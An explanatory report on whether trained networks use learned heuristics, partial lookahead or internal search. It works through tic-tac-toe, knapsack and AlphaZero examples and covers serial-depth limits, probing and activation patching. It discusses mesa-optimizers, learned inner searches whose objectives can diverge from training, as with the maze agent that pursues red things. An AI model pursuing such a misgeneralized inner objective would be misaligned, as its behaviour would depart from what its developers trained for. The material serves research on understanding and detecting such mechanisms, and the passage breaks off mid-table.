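# Learned heuristics and partial lookahead inside trained neural networks

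## What heuristics, search and lookahead are

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well on some task. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses, so engineers can know that a network plays strong chess without knowing how it chooses its moves. It may apply many learned rules of thumb, each tied to some feature of the position, or it may work through possible continuations and pick the move with the best outcome. Some researchers think that trained networks do a bit of both. In this hybrid picture, the network relies mostly on learned judgments and corrects them with a short, partial look at what may follow. Researchers in AI safety care which account is right because a system that searches for ways to reach an outcome may find some that never came up in training.

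### One position, several ways to choose

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand. The squares are numbered from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. In one position, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the center, and it is O's turn.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

O has six legal moves, but by symmetry there are only two kinds, corners and edges. Taking a corner loses, because if O takes 3, threatening the diagonal, X blocks at 7 and now threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O can block only one of them. If O instead takes an edge, such as 2, the game is a draw. X has to block the middle column at 8, which creates a single threat that O can block.

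A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to a judgment or action without examining consequences. A common one for tic-tac-toe is to take the center if it is free, otherwise a corner, otherwise an edge. In this position, the rule gives a corner, which loses. A *bag of heuristics* is a network whose behavior comes from many such rules added together, with no search.

Adding a rule to take an edge when the opponent holds opposite corners would fix this rule book. Hubinger et al. (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. An observer therefore can't tell from correct moves alone whether a player is searching or following a good enough rule book.

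*Search* is a process that considers several candidate actions or plans, scores them and selects one. A full search of the position above follows every line of play to the end of the game, at most 720 of them, and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. It finds that corners lose and edges draw, so it plays an edge. Chess has far too many lines of play for a full search. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper that laid out the basic design of chess programs, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per side, which gives roughly 10^120 lines of play. A machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move.

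Shannon's solution was to stop early and score the position the program had reached. *Lookahead* means computing what would follow from an action and using the result to choose the current action. Its *depth* is the number of future steps it covers, and the *evaluator* is the function that scores the state where it stops. Shannon wrote his evaluator by hand, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small corrections for pawn structure and mobility. In the networks this report covers, training produces the evaluator.

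Suppose O looks two steps ahead, at its own move and X's reply, which gives 30 positions. Let the evaluator f count the lines on which O needs just one more square, minus the lines on which X does. O picks the move i that maximizes the smallest value of f(i, j) over X's replies j. After a corner move, X's best reply leaves two threats for X and none for O, a score of −2. After an edge move, the worst case is −1. O therefore picks an edge, but the lookahead stopped before the end of the game, so it has not established that an edge move leads to a draw.

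If the evaluator f is instead the number of lines that contain no X minus the number that contain no O, the corner scores 0 and the edge −1 at the same depth. The lookahead therefore picks the corner, which is the losing move.

| Method | What it examines | O's move | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: center, corner, edge | The current board | Corner | Loss |
| Full search | Every line to the end | Edge | Draw |
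| Two steps, counting threats | 30 positions | Edge | Draw |
| Two steps, counting free lines | 30 positions | Corner | Loss |

A machine with a more accurate evaluator doesn't need to search as far ahead. Shannon describes an exact evaluator for Nim, a game in which players remove matches from piles. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is in a losing position if every column has an even number of ones. A machine using this rule needs to look only one move ahead. Chess evaluators are much less accurate, and Shannon noted that they mislead most in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, for example, counting the pieces puts White far ahead, even if Black is about to recapture.

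All four rows of the table also define a *policy*, a function that maps a state to probabilities over actions. (Shannon called this a "strategy".) A policy specifies these probabilities but not how the system computes them.

### How many steps fit into one run

A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. To do a two-step lookahead in one pass, the network has to construct the positions, score them, take the minimum over X's replies, and then take the maximum over O's moves. It can score all 30 positions in parallel, but it must compute the minima before the maximum.

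The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters and each working on the output of the layer below. Four layers compute f4(f3(f2(f1(x)))), whether the input x is easy or hard. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) contrasts this with a recurrent network, which applies one function repeatedly, f(f(f(f(x)))). More repetitions take more time but add no parameters, so a recurrent network can continue computing after a plain stack would have run out of layers.

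Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the count precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and measure the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding or comparing n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because the pairs can run in parallel. Finding the minimum over X's five replies would take three rounds, and the maximum over O's six moves another three. For a transformer with L layers, activations of width D and an input of T tokens (word pieces), the chain grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so its length is fixed for a given input length and rises only slowly as the input gets longer. For a recurrent network, which passes its state from each token to the next, the chain grows with (L + T) log D, so every extra token adds serial steps. At maximum input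 length, their upper bounds on the chain for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, run from 4,490 operations for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass, since complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems in general. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one, each blank depends on others being filled first, so extra processors do not help.

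These results cover only the worst case, though. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or come close enough. A chain of k steps also doesn't always need k layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow k successive links in a number of layers proportional to log k, on a task where recurrent networks of limited width need k layers. The number of layers in a particular network is therefore not a reliable measure of how far ahead it can look.

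Language models can also get around the limit by writing out their reasoning, because each token a model writes becomes input to its next forward pass. This supplies serial steps that one pass lacks. The limit still applies to *latent planning*, which takes place in the activations (the numbers that the layers produce on a given input) and never appears as text. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) also point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a standard transformer moves only upward through the layers, so lower layers can't use what a higher layer worked out at an earlier word.

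Some newer designs, such as looped transformers, sit in between. A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), some reporting suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

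### Optimizers, selection and control

Most of the vocabulary for asking whether such a network has goals comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behavior. For example, a designer optimized the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself is not an optimizer because it runs no search.

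Training a network is itself a search through possible parameter settings, and Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective guiding its search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the base optimizer's objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn the objective of reaching red things. It would do well in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and a red object, it could go to the object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues expected recurrence to make mesa-optimizers more likely, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search.

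In the tic-tac-toe position, the full search is an optimizer by this definition and the rule list is not, however many rules it contains. The two-step lookahead is harder to classify. It seems to qualify because it scores six candidates against an internal function, but that function counts threats or free lines and does not include winning.

Abram Demski thought the 2019 definition was too narrow and responded with an essay, *Selection vs Control*. In *selection*, a process can try many candidates and get a score for each, and only its final choice counts. His central example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly modifies a trial solution. In *control*, a system produces each action directly and cannot take it back. A thermostat does this, and so does a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world but still compute its steering from a formula.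 The missile has something like a target but does no search, so under the 2019 definition it has no goal. Demski doubts that this is the right place to draw the line, and suspects that systems become agent-like at some point before they involve search.

Demski's own examples blur the distinction. A chess program is a controller in the actual game, where every move is final, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. That selection also involves control, because evaluations take time and a good search has to decide which option to examine next. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system.

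Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's authors, accepted much of this in a reply. He defended the focus on selection with the intuition that, given a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. He had fairly low confidence in this argument, and added that harm comes from behavior, whatever the mechanism.

### Probes and activation patching

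If the definition depends on internal structure, researchers have to examine the network's internals to apply it. One tool for this is a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a given piece of information from the network's activations. For example, a researcher could run a tic-tac-toe network on many positions, record the activations of one layer, and train a probe to predict the square on which X will reply. High accuracy shows that the layer contains this information in a form the probe can extract.

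A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. X's forced reply follows from the board by an easy rule (find O's line of two and fill the gap), so a powerful probe could compute the reply from activations that only record where the pieces stand. Belinkov (2021) reports this worry about complex probes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, and it is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. Even a linear probe can find information that no later layer uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warn that researchers still have to be careful about what they infer from the presence of information.

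*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in part of its activations. The researcher replaces that part with activations from another input and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a language model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with the saved values. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark, and the model uses that information.

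Suppose a tic-tac-toe network keeps separate activations for each square and correctly prefers an edge in the position above. On a second board, the lower X is on 6 instead of 9, so X's block at 7 would create only one threat instead of two, and the corner is safe. Square 7 is empty on both boards. If copying square 7's activations from the second board into the first makes the network switch to the losing corner, then the original activations contained information, computed from the rest of the board, that kept the network from choosing that corner.

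That would be good evidence of use, but not of lookahead, since a learned pattern for opposite corners could produce the same signal at square 7 as calculating X's reply. Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it; copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the behavior requires two components, restoring only one does nothing. If one component can replace the other, breaking one may have little effect, and in language models backup components have made up for about 0.7 of a lost contribution. Patching also detects only what differs between the chosen inputs, and its results support no claim about inputs outside the tested set. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*,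 found that the results can also depend on the metric and on how the input is corrupted.

Researchers can use these tools to look for mechanisms between a list of rules and a full search. For example, a network might make most of its choices with a learned evaluator and look a few steps ahead in the kinds of position where doing so helped during training. The 2019 definition does not settle whether such a network has goals in the sense that a full search does. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledged in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for them.

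## The proposal that trained networks mix heuristics with partial search

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer did not specify what an internal search would look like in a real network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, advises researchers to look for "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" rather than a separate component that runs a clean algorithm. A clean algorithm, in the post's sense, applies the same simple step over and over, or would be easy to write as a Python program. An example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones.

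The post compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The player probably relies on heuristics and runs no tree search. But those heuristics come from years of play, including many explicit searches made with more time, so the move may be close to what a search would have found. With more time, a grandmaster looks ahead but prunes most lines by instinct and skips steps. In a familiar position, the player may already know the best play for the next five rounds.

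This analogy covers two different mechanisms. The one-second move comes from a pure heuristic that imitates the results of earlier searches, while the slower move combines heuristics with actual lookahead. A researcher who examined the internals of a network that used only the heuristic would find no trace of future moves, even if the network played just as well.

### Why a clean search would fit badly into a forward pass

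A search program can call one evaluator at every node of its tree, but a plain transformer that needs the same evaluator at five layers has to learn it five times. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says this duplication wastes limited space. It also says that if a network with n layers could run only n steps of MCTS, it would probably do worse than one that used those layers for heuristics. The post argues that most tasks don't need open-ended search, because complicated heuristics approximate a bounded search well enough.

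Networks can also do many things in parallel. Through superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. According to the post, training is likely to use this capacity to perform several steps at once, or to store compressed rules that miss some corner cases.

The architecture still allows some lookahead. Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream, a running vector for each token, and adds its result to it. Attention can narrow a large set of options to a few, the next layers can compute something about those few, and a later layer can evaluate the outcome. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without MCTS. The post acknowledges that the network might be simulating moves, or that its heuristics might be good enough without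 simulation.

In graph search, too, lookahead can cover far more steps than the network has layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can take into account what is reachable within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps when it chooses where to go next in a graph. Each added layer roughly doubles this radius, since it can join two known stretches into one of twice the length. Five layers cover 5 steps, and ten layers cover 129. This result shows only that suitable parameters exist. Their proof that training can find a graph search covers only a two-layer model, which is trained on a curated curriculum and writes out its steps. Reachability is also easier to determine than the value of a chess position, because there is no opponent.

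A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also objected to the argument about reuse. The commenter argued that if superposition lets a layer do so much at once, the network may have room for a copy of the same search step in every layer, especially if that step helps on many tasks. One of the post's authors replied that some other use of the space would probably be better, but was very uncertain.

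Commenters also raised in-context learning, in which a transformer picks up a pattern from examples in its input. According to one commenter, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer that did about as well on such examples as a small network given 5,000 steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) trained a probe that recovered the weights of a linear model from a transformer's activations, apparently with more success at later layers. That pattern would fit a transformer that refines an estimate by repeating a step, which is close to a clean algorithm. The post's author had read this literature more as a hypothesis than a finding.

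The post limits its reasoning to architectures like those of its time, and acknowledges that every argument would need to be reconsidered for architectures with more recurrence. Looped transformers are one such architecture.

If the post is right, mesa-optimization has no clear starting point. GPT-2 would do a little of it and GPT-3 a little more, and no single discovery would be a clear warning sign. According to the post, findings from small networks are also unlikely to carry over to large ones, because each network would have its own patchwork of rules.

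### Predictions that a study could refute

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* commits itself to the following predictions. (A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out one computation.)

- Networks that solve problems usually given to optimizers do not do so by applying the same procedure repeatedly. A model trained on small optimization tasks such as knapsack problems will rediscover neither the recursive nor the dynamic-programming solution. It will use heuristics that have aspects of the optimization procedure but otherwise differ from it.
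- The same holds for maze-solving models and for networks trained to play chess.
- When a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 plays chess, it does not call an internal optimizer. Most of its decisions come from highly refined heuristics learned from the training data.
- A model uses different circuits for games that the same clean algorithm could solve. GPT-3, for example, would choose a Go move with a different circuit than a chess move, although MCTS could in theory handle both.

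In a knapsack problem, the solver picks items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the items are A (weight 6, value 9) and B and C (each weight 5, value 7). A common heuristic takes items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. It takes A, has no room for anything else, and ends with a value of 9, while B and C together give 14.

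Dynamic programming instead fills in a table. The entry V(i, c) is the highest value that the first i items can give at capacity c, and each row follows from the one before. If item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ and fits into capacity c, then

V(i, c) = max( V(i−1, c), V(i−1, c−wᵢ) + vᵢ ).

For the three items, V(3, 10) = max(9, 7 + 7) = 14, where the second 7 is the earlier entry V(2, 5). A researcher could therefore probe a network's activations for V(2, 5) and patch in a different value. If the answer changed as the formula requires, for this and other entries, the network would be running the algorithm the post predicts it won't find.

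One commenter expected this in networks with more layers than the largest item weight, and perhaps an approximate version in shallower ones. An author replied that finding this would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit. The author had already trained some small networks on optimization tasks but had not found time to interpret them.

*KNARsack* (2025) comes close to the proposed experiment, but it trained a network to produce the table row by row, so it did not test what the network would discover alone. An earlier attempt to train one model both to build the table and to read off the solution was too unstable. This fits the prediction, but only weakly, because the network was still following a prescribed method.

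Results from other tasks are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) examines transformers trained on text from formal grammars, which a parser can analyze using a table of the phrases that cover each stretch of text. The models' hidden states contained the necessary table entries, and both the hidden states and attention showed traces of the rule for combining them. The paper concludes that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but that identifying which version they use is nearly impossible. This counts against the general idea behind the knapsack prediction, although parsing a sentence is a different task from choosing the best of several options.

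The transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned to find shortest paths by comparing distances between its representations of the graph's edges. The paper contrasts this with a model trained on binary trees that works iteratively, layer by layer. Two networks trained on similar problems can evidently learn different methods, one closer to a heuristic and the other closer to search.

One commenter disagreed with the prediction about separate circuits. The commenter agreed that GPT-3 would not run an optimizer for chess, but expected networks to contain generally useful problem-solving circuits that many other parts use. An author asked what such circuits would look like in GPT-3, because nobody could test for them without some description.

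### Whether training favors search at all

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect trained networks to search. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure with an objective takes less space to specify than all the choices it would produce. A program that searches through chess moves can be much shorter than a book of openings. But *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), part of the same work, notes that many models use far more computation in training than in running. It predicts that training will do most of the optimizing for these models and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", though it names Go, chess and shogi as problem cases.

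Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects the compression argument's measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given behavior, however long that program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, does well on this measure because its program is short. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a computation of fixed size, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory. Under these limits, a shorter program gains little, and every candidate that a network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy.

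Vendrov's argument applies only to search in the sense of selection, so it does not rule out networks that pursue targets by control. It also excludes tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where a network has no shortcut to use instead of search.

A game proposed in the discussion of the 2019 paper is an extreme case of this exception. The game starts with a random string. On each turn, the player adds A or B, and the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. There are 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and no visible feature of the string indicates which ones win, so heuristics seem useless. The participant who had claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance then restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define them.

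The commenter tailcalled asked Vendrov why the choice had to be between pure search and none. tailcalled expected that, in the limit, a network would learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that networks might already be doing something like this. But Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acted, because those steps would contribute only a tiny part of the optimization, and most of it would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal.

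Anyone who makes this reply accepts most of the claims that the hybrid view depends on. Even a small amount of lookahead can decide between two moves that the heuristics rate about equally, and Vendrov's argument about how much computation search requires doesn't rule that out.

John Wentworth, a researcher who had defended the compression argument, objected to the definition. Wentworth defines search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution that scores well, and considers listing actions and checking their consequences only the brute-force version. People solving a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and Wentworth counts that as search. Wentworth's separate essay *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives two further reasons to expect search in trained networks. Some heuristics are useful for a wide range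 of goals, and search is recursive, since solving a subproblem is itself a search.

Vendrov replied that people consider perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, and that this is not very search-like. Vendrov also thought that Wentworth's definition included Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a system of equations without trying any candidates. Another commenter thought that it would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

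### Search over threats and compressed positions

*Searching for Search* (2022) accepts much of the case against clean search in transformers, including the inefficiency of relearning an evaluator in several places, and then discusses other forms search could take. It counts finding one solution among 2^N candidates as N bits of optimization. Some of those bits can come from a better description of the problem. A description that halves the number of candidates supplies one bit before the process evaluates any of them.

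Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit. They recall real positions much better than novices do, but the advantage disappears on random boards because their units fit only arrangements that come up in play. A network that learned similar units could search over far fewer possibilities, but strongly compressed information is harder for researchers to tell from noise.

A process can also search over constraints, which are conditions that any solution must meet. In the tic-tac-toe position from the previous section, X wants square 3 or 7, so O needs a move that forces X to reply somewhere else. Only an edge does this. O has now ruled out the corners, which are the losing moves, by thinking about two squares, without constructing any of the 30 positions that the two-step lookahead scored.

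A probe trained to find those 30 positions in such a player would fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the player uses only heuristics. *Searching for Search* warns about this kind of mistake. A study intended to test whether a network considers candidates actually tests whether the network represents them in a form that the chosen method can detect.

The post also includes a guess about a pattern specific to transformers. Early layers often seem to contain a provisional answer that later layers refine. A network might use that first answer to identify constraints, then use the constraints to improve the answer. But the post leaves open the possibility that transformers are a giant bag of heuristics and do nothing that anyone would call search.

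### Planning made out of heuristics

Hudson, who returned to the question in 2024, thinks the contrast between search and heuristics does not hold inside a network. A forward pass cannot run a search of unlimited length, so it has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. The only difference between a network that searches and one that doesn't is then how their heuristics fit together.

Hudson compares three methods: generating random options and keeping the best, improving a single option by gradient descent, and repeatedly discarding half of the remaining options. They have so little in common that a definition broad enough to cover them all gives a researcher no idea what to look for. Hudson therefore suggests looking for the substeps from which a search could be built, and offers a list that makes no claim to be complete:

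- generating options, eliminating them or modifying them
- evaluating options with a score, or comparing them without one
- merging several options into fewer, or splitting them into more
- regrouping or reordering the options, or keeping them while changing how the process considers the input
- selecting some options for further steps, including the final choice

Some of these operations are interchangeable. For example, merging two options amounts to modifying one and eliminating the other. Still, "evaluating" is a more specific thing to look for than "search", and finding it in a network would be strong evidence that the network does some search.

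The claim that bounded search must consist of heuristics is too strong if a heuristic is a rule that ignores consequences. The two-step lookahead in tic-tac-toe is bounded, and a network could carry it out exactly. Each operation is simple, but together they examine consequences. Hudson's point holds better for large problems, where a network has to skip most of the search tree and needs a learned rule for what to skip.

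*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) extends the idea with its "heuristics hypothesis". It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup, a piece of arithmetic or a logical rule. Under this hypothesis, each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The post leaves open that language models may search or plan, but proposes treating planning as something that heuristics implement. The post's guess is that one forward pass might break down into between a thousand and a million heuristics.

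With enough heuristics in the bag, this describes any computation, as the post admits. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they combine. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of simple logic gates. The same commenter suggested limits that would make the idea a real hypothesis, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others below it, or a model having fewer than 50 layers of them. The author preferred to do more experiments before committing to numbers.

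The two sides can largely agree on a mechanism and still describe it differently, as they did in an exchange about ciphers under the same post. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decodes shifts of 13 unusually well, which memorized rules could explain, since that shift is the most common in its training data. But GPT-4 also does better on short shifts than on long ones, and one commenter took this as evidence of a general algorithm. The post's author proposed instead that the model has rules for moving a letter by one place and can combine only a limited number of them, then added that this might fit the commenter's definition of an algorithm.

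### What each view expects inside a network

Some of these disputes would remain even if a network were completely understood. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, has a policy network that can choose moves without the program's tree search. One participant in the discussion with Vendrov was sure that this network performs search, while Vendrov expected that it does not. Vendrov then agreed that the disagreement was probably about definitions. The argument over whether a few steps of gradient descent count as search is of the same kind.

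Some questions can be answered without agreeing on what counts as search. Researchers can investigate whether a network computes the consequences of particular actions, and use patching to test whether its choice depends on the result. They can also count how many options it considers and check whether the same components perform these computations in different tasks. Only *Clarifying mesa-optimization* lists its expectations as tests, but the other positions also imply some.

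| View | Expected finding | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Problem-solving machinery that serves many goals, with little enumeration | Separate methods for each task, with nothing in common |
| *Clarifying mesa-optimization* | Many rules with some search-like steps, and different circuits for different games | One procedure repeated across layers, such as the knapsack table |
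| Vendrov | Features mapped directly to actions, except where a task offers no shortcuts | Many candidates evaluated in an ordinary task |
| *Searching for Search* | If there is search, candidates in the form of threats, constraints or compressed positions | A search that lists complete moves and positions in plain form |
| Hudson | Substeps such as evaluating or eliminating options, each built from heuristics | A complete textbook search that does not rely on learned shortcuts |
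| Heuristics hypothesis | Small, understandable rules that combine, in places, into planning | Computation that people cannot understand even after breaking it into parts |

A short lookahead in a chess network would be compatible with most rows of this table. To distinguish between them, a study would also have to show how the network arrives at the future moves, and whether it does so outside the patterns in its training data. Early evidence is likely to favor heuristics because simple rules are easier for researchers to recover than complex structures, as noted in the heuristics post.

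## Game engines that combine a learned evaluator with tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network that judges positions and moves with a hand-written search program that uses those judgments to look ahead. Because the search is a separate program, researchers don't need to probe activations to know that the engine searches, and they can switch the search off to measure how well the network plays alone.

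Earlier chess engines also combined an evaluator with search, but they relied more on search and less on the evaluator. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes Stockfish, which won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish evaluated positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features and searched 70 million positions per second. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first played out pending captures and checks, which addressed the mid-exchange problem Shannon had noted. AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions per second, but it made up for this by concentrating on the most promising lines, and it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

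### One round of the search

The network takes a position s and returns two outputs. One is a policy p, with a probability for each move, and the other is a value v, an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the tree search that AlphaGo Zero builds on these outputs, and AlphaZero's search is very similar. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores a prior P(s, a), a visit count N(s, a) and a mean value Q(s, a). Each round has three steps:

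- **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U at each point until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
- **Evaluation.** The network runs once on the new position. Its move probabilities become the priors for the moves from there, and v becomes the position's score.
- **Backup.** The program returns along the path, adds 1 to the visit count of every move on it, and averages v into each move's Q.

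The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the policy gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. The bonus shrinks as the search visits the move more often, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

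Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits to three moves. The square root is then 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The program follows B, although A has the higher prior and the higher mean value. If the new position beyond B scores 0.8, B's mean rises to (3 × 0.40 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.50, and the next round follows B again. If the new position scores 0, B's mean falls to 0.30 and the search returns to A.

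During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds of search per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature. A low τ concentrates the choice on the most-visited move. The learned policy narrows the tree, and the learned evaluator's estimate replaces further search below the position where a round stops.

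### Training a policy on visit counts

The visit counts usually give better advice than the policy that guided the search, so AlphaGo Zero uses them as training targets. The program plays games against itself and records three things for each position: the position s, the search probabilities π from the visit counts, and the eventual result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

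l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to be closer to the actual result, and the second trains the policy to be closer to the search probabilities. The last term, with a small constant k, penalizes large parameters.

If the search above ended with 400 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C, the target at τ = 1 would be 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's own probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which make the middle term about 1.09. That term reaches its minimum of about 0.75 when the policy matches the target. After training on enough positions of this kind, the network gives in one forward pass roughly the answer that the search needed 1,600 rounds to reach. The next search starts from this better policy and produces better targets. Since each search builds on a network that imitates earlier searches, the policy can reflect more lookahead than any single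 search carried out.

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes the two kinds of optimization that these engines combine. *Direct optimization* computes an answer from scratch for each situation, as tree search does. *Amortized optimization* learns a function from problems to solutions using a dataset of solved cases, and applies it to new problems. The name refers to spreading a large one-time computation over many later uses that each take little computation. Millidge counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because its direct optimizer uses amortized predictions to decide where to start and to estimate what a position is worth.

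With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, whereas an amortized optimizer only models its dataset of solutions as well as possible. Millidge therefore expects that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior, while an amortized one can depart only as far as its network generalizes. AlphaGo Zero's training loop loosens that limit because the search keeps improving the dataset on which the network trains.

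In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that arises inside a network trained for amortized optimization. Millidge thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a powerful one would be hard to implement in a fixed-length forward pass without recurrence. That is plausible for a tree search like AlphaZero's, but Ma and Sojoudi's result on graphs shows that some kinds of lookahead need far fewer layers than lookahead steps.

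The training loss compares only the policy's output with the search's visit counts, so a network could match them with or without looking ahead internally. However, the network's playing strength without tree search shows how much of the search's benefit it has learned.

### Playing strength without the tree

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a Go tournament alongside the complete program, which had five seconds per move. The complete program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, which was 2,130 points above the raw network's 3,055. A lead of just 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so most of the program's superhuman strength depended on search. The raw network was nevertheless close to AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using tree search on 176 graphics processors.

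In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested amortization without self-play. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 score each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained transformers on the 15.3 billion scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, plays the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles it was tested on, which memorization can't explain because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

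The same paper compares this network with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs, so they are not comparable with ratings from games against humans.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
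| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
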